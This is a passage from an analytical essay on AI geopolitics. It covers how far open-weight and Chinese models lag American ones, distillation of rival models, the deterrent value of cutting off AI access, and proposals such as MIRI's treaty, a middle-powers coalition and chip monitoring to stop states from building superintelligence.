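Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Since Chinese companies now make many of the strongest open-weight models, a state that had to rely on them would probably lag by between three and seven months.

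Both figures are based on benchmark scores, and the true lag could be longer. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Closed models can also exist for some time before the public sees them, as Mythos did, so comparing release dates misses part of the American lead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These shares are a poor guide to quality because OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, attracts developers who shop around, often on price, while many large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the rise also cannot be a reaction to an order issued in June 2026.

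#### Training on a rival's answers

Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, works well. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model along with several smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of the smaller models scored 72.6 percent on a competition mathematics test. The same starting model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

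DeepSeek could query its own model as often as it liked when copying it, but a Chinese developer copying an American model has to get past the country and ownership bans. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, few enough for many of them to pass for ordinary customers. The accusation comes from a competitor that favours tighter restrictions on China, and even if the numbers are right, they do not show how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

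Distillation shortens the lag but is unlikely to remove it, since a copier can't start until it can query the original model. Vetted release makes copying much harder because it limits who can send those queries. Anthropic can watch a few dozen known partners far more closely than millions of subscribers, and a partner that suddenly requested a million worked examples would stand out.

### Losing a model for a while, or always being behind

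Suppose the best model improves by 10 points a month on some scale of usefulness, and the best substitute is always four months behind. Anyone who has to use the substitute is 40 points worse off for as long as the restriction lasts.

| Restriction | Points lost, times months, in the first year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | 24 | 24 |
| Three months | 120 | 120 |
| Permanent | 480 | 2,400 |

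A three-month cut-off also forces customers to rebuild their systems around another model, and some may not switch back. Otherwise the damage ends when access returns.

For most civilian purposes even the permanent lag is tolerable. A hospital gets each improvement four months late, but it does get it.

A lag in access to new models does more harm when a country is competing with an adversary. If each new model finds software flaws that earlier ones missed, a country that loses access for three months can check its systems as soon as access returns, but a country that is always four months behind will keep facing attackers who can find flaws it cannot. This assumes that the attackers have the better model, since the lag gives them no advantage if they use the same open-weight model as the defenders. Vetted partners with early access may also fix widely used software for everyone, though they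 will not fix a foreign government's own systems.

### When losing a model could deter a state

A target that is cut off from an AI model loses the difference in value between that model and the best one it can still get. Suppose AI is worth 300 a year to a government. If Washington blocks one developer's newest model and a rival American model is 98 percent as useful, the government loses 6 a year. If Washington blocks every American model and the best open-weight model is 90 percent as useful, the government loses 30. Neither loss would deter it from doing something worth 100 to it, even if the cut-off were certain. The threat could work only if the substitutes were far worse, or if the government were in a contest that a small advantage might decide.

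A threat to cut off models has some advantages over an ordinary embargo. The target cannot stockpile a hosted model the way Italy stockpiled coal, though it can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. The restriction can begin within hours, before the target has time to adjust. A target that complies can also have its access back the next day, which makes a promise to restore it more believable.

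These advantages are of little use against China because the developers have already cut off its official access. Washington could threaten only to close the unofficial routes, which it is trying to do anyway.

Deterrence is more likely to work on a state that still has access and has a choice to make. For example, the United States might threaten to cut off a Gulf government's access to all American models if it let smugglers send chips to China through its ports. The threat could deter only if the government knew which conduct was forbidden and believed that it would keep its access if it complied.

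The June order set a bad precedent because it demanded nothing of any foreign government and treated Britain, an ally, no better than China.

The order did change Anthropic's conduct, though, in under three weeks. Few states depend on Washington as much as Anthropic did. The company could not move to another jurisdiction, its officials were meeting the government almost daily, and the government granted relief once the company had satisfied it.

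### Whether allies will look elsewhere

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that an overnight cut-off shows every foreign government and business that depending on American AI is risky, and that the most likely alternatives are Chinese or open-weight. They note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. However, K2-Think came out in 2025, so it shows only that good alternatives existed before anyone had a reason to fear being cut off.

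An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, takes nearly the opposite view of what allies need. It argues that access to the best models will be vital to the security of countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and that they would find it very hard to build their own. It recommends that they use more American AI, because a supplier loses more by cutting off a large customer, and that they press for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

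Allies would still need something to threaten in return. The essay suggests that if Washington refused them access, they could offer their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. This is a much bigger threat than switching to Qwen, since American AI depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. It is also much less credible, because these countries rely on the United States for defence, and the essay concedes that the idea is far outside what their politicians would now consider.

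The disagreement is partly about which customers are at stake. A company that wants a customer service assistant can switch to an open-weight model and barely notice the difference, but a cybersecurity agency facing a well-equipped attacker cannot as easily accept a model that is four months old. If the June order were repeated, American developers would therefore probably lose ordinary commercial customers first, while allied security services kept asking for access.

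Building an alternative would be slow. DW cites Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, who says Europe has under 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. He would benefit if they did, but a second supplier outside the United States would protect allies from an American cut-off better than any promise from Washington, and would reduce Washington's leverage over them.

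## Proposals to isolate states that pursue superintelligence

When Washington cut off Fable 5, allied governments asked for better access to American AI. Some AI safety researchers want governments like these to take on the much harder task of stopping anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

The American government now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use it more narrowly, for AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such a system. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the first state to do so might gain a decisive advantage over all the others, which gives each of them a reason to race, and in a race humanity could lose control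 of AI altogether. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to stop their rivals by force, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Economic penalties would be a less dangerous way to try to stop a rival.

An embargo might come too late if it starts after a state has superintelligence, because that state could be strong enough to ignore it or might no longer control its own AI. The penalties therefore have to apply to earlier steps, such as a large training run, whereas an embargo on an invader can start after the invasion. Acting earlier also helps the states imposing the penalties, because the target can halt a training run to have them lifted.

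### The middle-powers proposal

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is about countries too weak to compete with the United States and China in AI. Left alone, they can only ally themselves with one of the two and hope that it still respects their independence after it wins. The paper proposes that they join forces instead:

1. A group of countries signs an agreement without waiting for either superpower. It takes effect once the members account for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.
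2. Members stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. The agreement lists the kinds of AI research it forbids and a penalty for each. As the research becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. All members impose each penalty together, so that outsiders know what to expect and any retaliation falls on the whole group.
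5. Members treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.
6. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then face isolation.

The European Union and India alone could roughly meet both thresholds, which is enough to start a coalition but probably not to deter a superpower. If the coalition's share of the relevant trade were also 20 percent, and a quarter of that leaked, an embargo would cost the target in the first section's example only 45. The share could be much higher in chipmaking because of ASML. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

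The trade restrictions in the second step also weaken the threat slightly, because they apply to every non-member, including one that does no dangerous research. If a superpower outside the group loses 30 points to them whether or not it does the research, only the remaining 105 points of a 135-point embargo deter it. It could avoid the 30-point loss by joining, but it would then have to accept inspections as well as give up the research.

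The plan resembles Article 16 as the League's founders wrote it, with automatic penalties and shared losses, and its members could loosen it as the League's members loosened Article 16. The paper identifies timing as the main problem and concedes that complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, because the prospect of total victory could make even enormous temporary losses acceptable.

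#### The exchange over American pressure

A commenter on the forum LessWrong made the same point about timing, and thought the danger would begin when leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away. Alex Amadori, replying on the paper's behalf, found this reasonable and said it was why the plan includes "the more extreme measures". He added that severe economic measures could slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, which is an argument for using those economic measures for denial rather than deterrence.

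The commenter also objected that Washington could pressure members one at a time. Amadori called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect.

Suppose stopping superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a middle power, and its membership raises the coalition's chance of success by five percentage points. Membership is then worth 50 to it, more than the 40 it would lose from an embargo. But if the United States offers it trade and defence favours worth 30 to stay out, it does better to accept, because joining would gain it only 10. The coalition could keep it only by imposing a penalty of more than 20 for defecting, and would have to punish a country under American protection while already in an economic war with the United States.

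If the same government valued stopping superintelligence at 2,000, it would stay even without that penalty. Amadori relies mainly on this motive. He thinks it would be hard to tempt leaders who believe that, even in the best case, an all-powerful United States would in effect dismantle their state.

Few governments seem to believe this today. Leicht describes middle powers as overextended and unwilling to sacrifice their own interests for a global mission, and objects that the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Forethought suggests that they could instead help the United States stay ahead of China and bargain for protection in return. To make the bargain hold, it mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, and advises nuclear-armed middle powers to keep the ability to strike back. Such a bargain may be no easier to achieve, but a government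 can pursue it without embargoing its main ally.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of its executive council. The two would use their influence to bring in nearly every other country.

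Scher and colleagues think a partial pause would not last. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The agreement's main trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The ban is strict enough to rule out a training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the limit, but people could keep using existing models.

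A fixed limit on computation would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a training run too small to require reporting could then match one that the agreement now bans. They therefore want to ban some AI research too, which they admit is "normally a bad idea".

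States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, chipmaking equipment and the members' data centres. In a post about such states, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services. For any state that moves towards superintelligence, it describes measures that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. MIRI's *Summary* says the agreement would also allow narrow military operations if nothing else works.

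The post also proposes rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, so it could not join to get chips and then leave with them.

If Anyone Builds It's companion treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would share decisions more widely. It proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so no single government could veto them. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the council would not have to prove what a government intended. This removes one excuse for delay.

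#### Third countries and the two leaders

This agreement would probably deter most third countries. The two leaders and their allies control nearly the whole supply of advanced chips, and sanctions on a smaller economy would cost them little. A country with few chips also has only a small chance of reaching superintelligence, so it gives up little by complying.

But MIRI warns that a single reckless project could undo the whole effort, so deterring most states would not be enough. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. North Korea endured the sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller's evidence that American sanctions deterred dependent states but failed against insulated ones is encouraging for nuclear policy, but for a policy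 that must not fail even once, it mainly shows that the failure would come from insulated states.

The agreement would constrain its two leading states, the United States and China, much less. If China broke it, American sanctions would hurt, but so would the threat that the United States would resume its own programme or attack Chinese data centres. MIRI expects that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other countries with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and race too. Mulder's account of the 1930s suggests that expecting isolation also gives a government a reason to hurry.

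Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither superpower is worried enough to sign. They propose to start with transparency measures and build up from there.

States might find a smaller demand easier to accept. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The MIRI agreement, by contrast, could last for decades. A state that complied with the slowdown would have to delay superintelligence but not give it up, so a smaller penalty could be enough to keep it in compliance.

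### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a way to make advanced AI development safe without halting it. An international agency would write safety rules and check whether countries followed them. The countries that make the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would sell large quantities of those chips only to countries the agency had found compliant.

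Under this plan, a country gets no chips until it qualifies, so the burden of proof falls on the buyer, as it did under Britain's wartime blacklist. This removes much of the difficulty for governments, because nobody has to impose a penalty. They find it easier to leave a sale unapproved than to agree on an embargo during a crisis.

Each chip would have an identity number in a registry. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would check a random sample. A chip could also show roughly where it was by answering an encrypted signal, since answers from farther away take longer to arrive. Some chips might need regular permission from abroad to keep working, which would let the coalition punish a country that had already stockpiled chips.

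The plan could work well against a country such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield names as large importers without effective rules for advanced AI. Such a country would gain little by refusing safety rules and would lose its supply of new chips. It would also know how to get them back. Belfield expects resentment, because the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have advanced AI and countries that are not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons.

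American controls, however, already deny China the best chips. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to earn them, but he also expects the agency to consist of American allies. China would have to believe that its rivals would certify it fairly, and that the United States would then give up a lead it has spent years protecting. The plan also does not threaten the United States, which would help run it.

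### Whether anyone would see a breach

A threat can deter only the breaches that the target expects others to notice. If inspectors would detect eight breaches in ten and the coalition would act on nine in ten of those, the chance of a penalty is 72 percent. Although both rates are high, that is just below the 74 percent needed for deterrence in the first section's example.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip monitoring into watching the chips in known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors can cut the power to a known facility if they have doubts, and so few companies make advanced chips that governments could track each chip from the factory. They do not consider whether governments would agree to these measures.

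Hidden chips are the weak point of such proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

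The MIRI agreement would require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times smaller. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take just over three weeks, and satellites might well miss it.

One such run would fall far short of superintelligence. The limit is low partly to leave a margin for missed violations, and to go much further, a state would need more chips or better methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so inspectors would also interview these people, and the agreement would protect whistleblowers.

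A middle-power coalition would have none of this access unless a superpower let its inspectors in. It could see large American and Chinese data centres and would hear about new models when companies announced them. But the proposal's supporters worry most about AI that automates AI research, which a company can develop inside its own offices for months before announcing anything. The coalition might disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line until it was too late to act.

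### If the prize grows

The first section's example assumed a gain of 100. That would be the expected gain if superintelligence were worth 1,000 to a superpower and its leaders thought their programme had a one in ten chance of achieving it. If a technical advance raised their estimate to one in five, the expected gain would double to 200. An embargo would still cost them only 135, so they would go ahead even if they were certain of being embargoed.

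| What changes | Expected gain | Cost if imposed | Chance of imposition needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: share 0.6, leakage 0.25 | 200 | 135 | none is enough |
| Leakage falls to zero | 200 | 180 | none is enough |
| Share rises to 0.9 | 200 | 202.5 | above 0.99 |
| Share rises to 0.9 and leakage falls to 0.1 | 200 | 243 | above 0.82 |
| The target would also lose a reward worth 100 | 200 | 235 | above 0.85 |
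| The coalition acts before the advance | 100 | 135 | above 0.74 |

Even with better customs enforcement, the coalition has to grow. It cannot reach a 90 percent share without the other superpower or nearly all of the target's remaining trading partners.

A reward for compliance helps deter a state if the state would lose the reward, along with its trade, by defecting. Access to the coalition's chips might be valuable enough to sway a small country, but it would matter little to the United States, whose companies already design most of them. For a superpower, the most valuable reward is probably its rival's restraint, and only an agreement that includes the rival can offer that. This is a strong argument for MIRI's design over the middle-powers plan, if the two governments would ever sign it.

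Acting early looks like the easiest improvement, and both the middle-powers paper and MIRI recommend it. When superintelligence seems far away, a superpower has less to gain from pursuing it, but other governments also have less reason to accept losses to stop it. A vivid demonstration of danger would bring more members into the coalition, but it might also convince a superpower that it was close to winning. The coalition therefore needs to form before such a demonstration, on evidence that has not yet persuaded many governments.

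### The danger to the winner

The proposers' best reply is that the table overstates what a state gains by winning the race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals may go to war to stop a state from building it, and the winner may lose control of what it has built. A state that puts its own survival first should therefore want to stay out of the race.

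Suppose the superpower would lose 5,000 points if it lost control of its AI, five times what victory is worth. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. If the superpower's leaders believe a successful programme would carry a 10 percent chance of losing control, their expected gain from trying falls from 200 points to 80. The original coalition, with its 135-point embargo, could then deter them if they thought an embargo at least 60 percent likely.

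With these numbers, the embargo changes the decision only for leaders who put the danger between about 5 and 17 percent. Leaders who put it lower would race even if an embargo were certain, and those who put it higher would stay out of the race without one. Persuading leaders that the danger is real could therefore do more to deter them than enlarging the coalition.

However, people who believe in the danger are still building these systems. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. They also report that Elon Musk takes part because he thinks superintelligence would arrive even if he did not.

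Musk's reasoning is the main difficulty for the reply. If a rival will certainly build superintelligence anyway, and would be just as likely to lose control of it, a superpower that holds back faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. In the example, the gain from trying returns to 180, more than the loss from the embargo. A coalition would therefore have to threaten both superpowers and convince each that the threat was also restraining the other.
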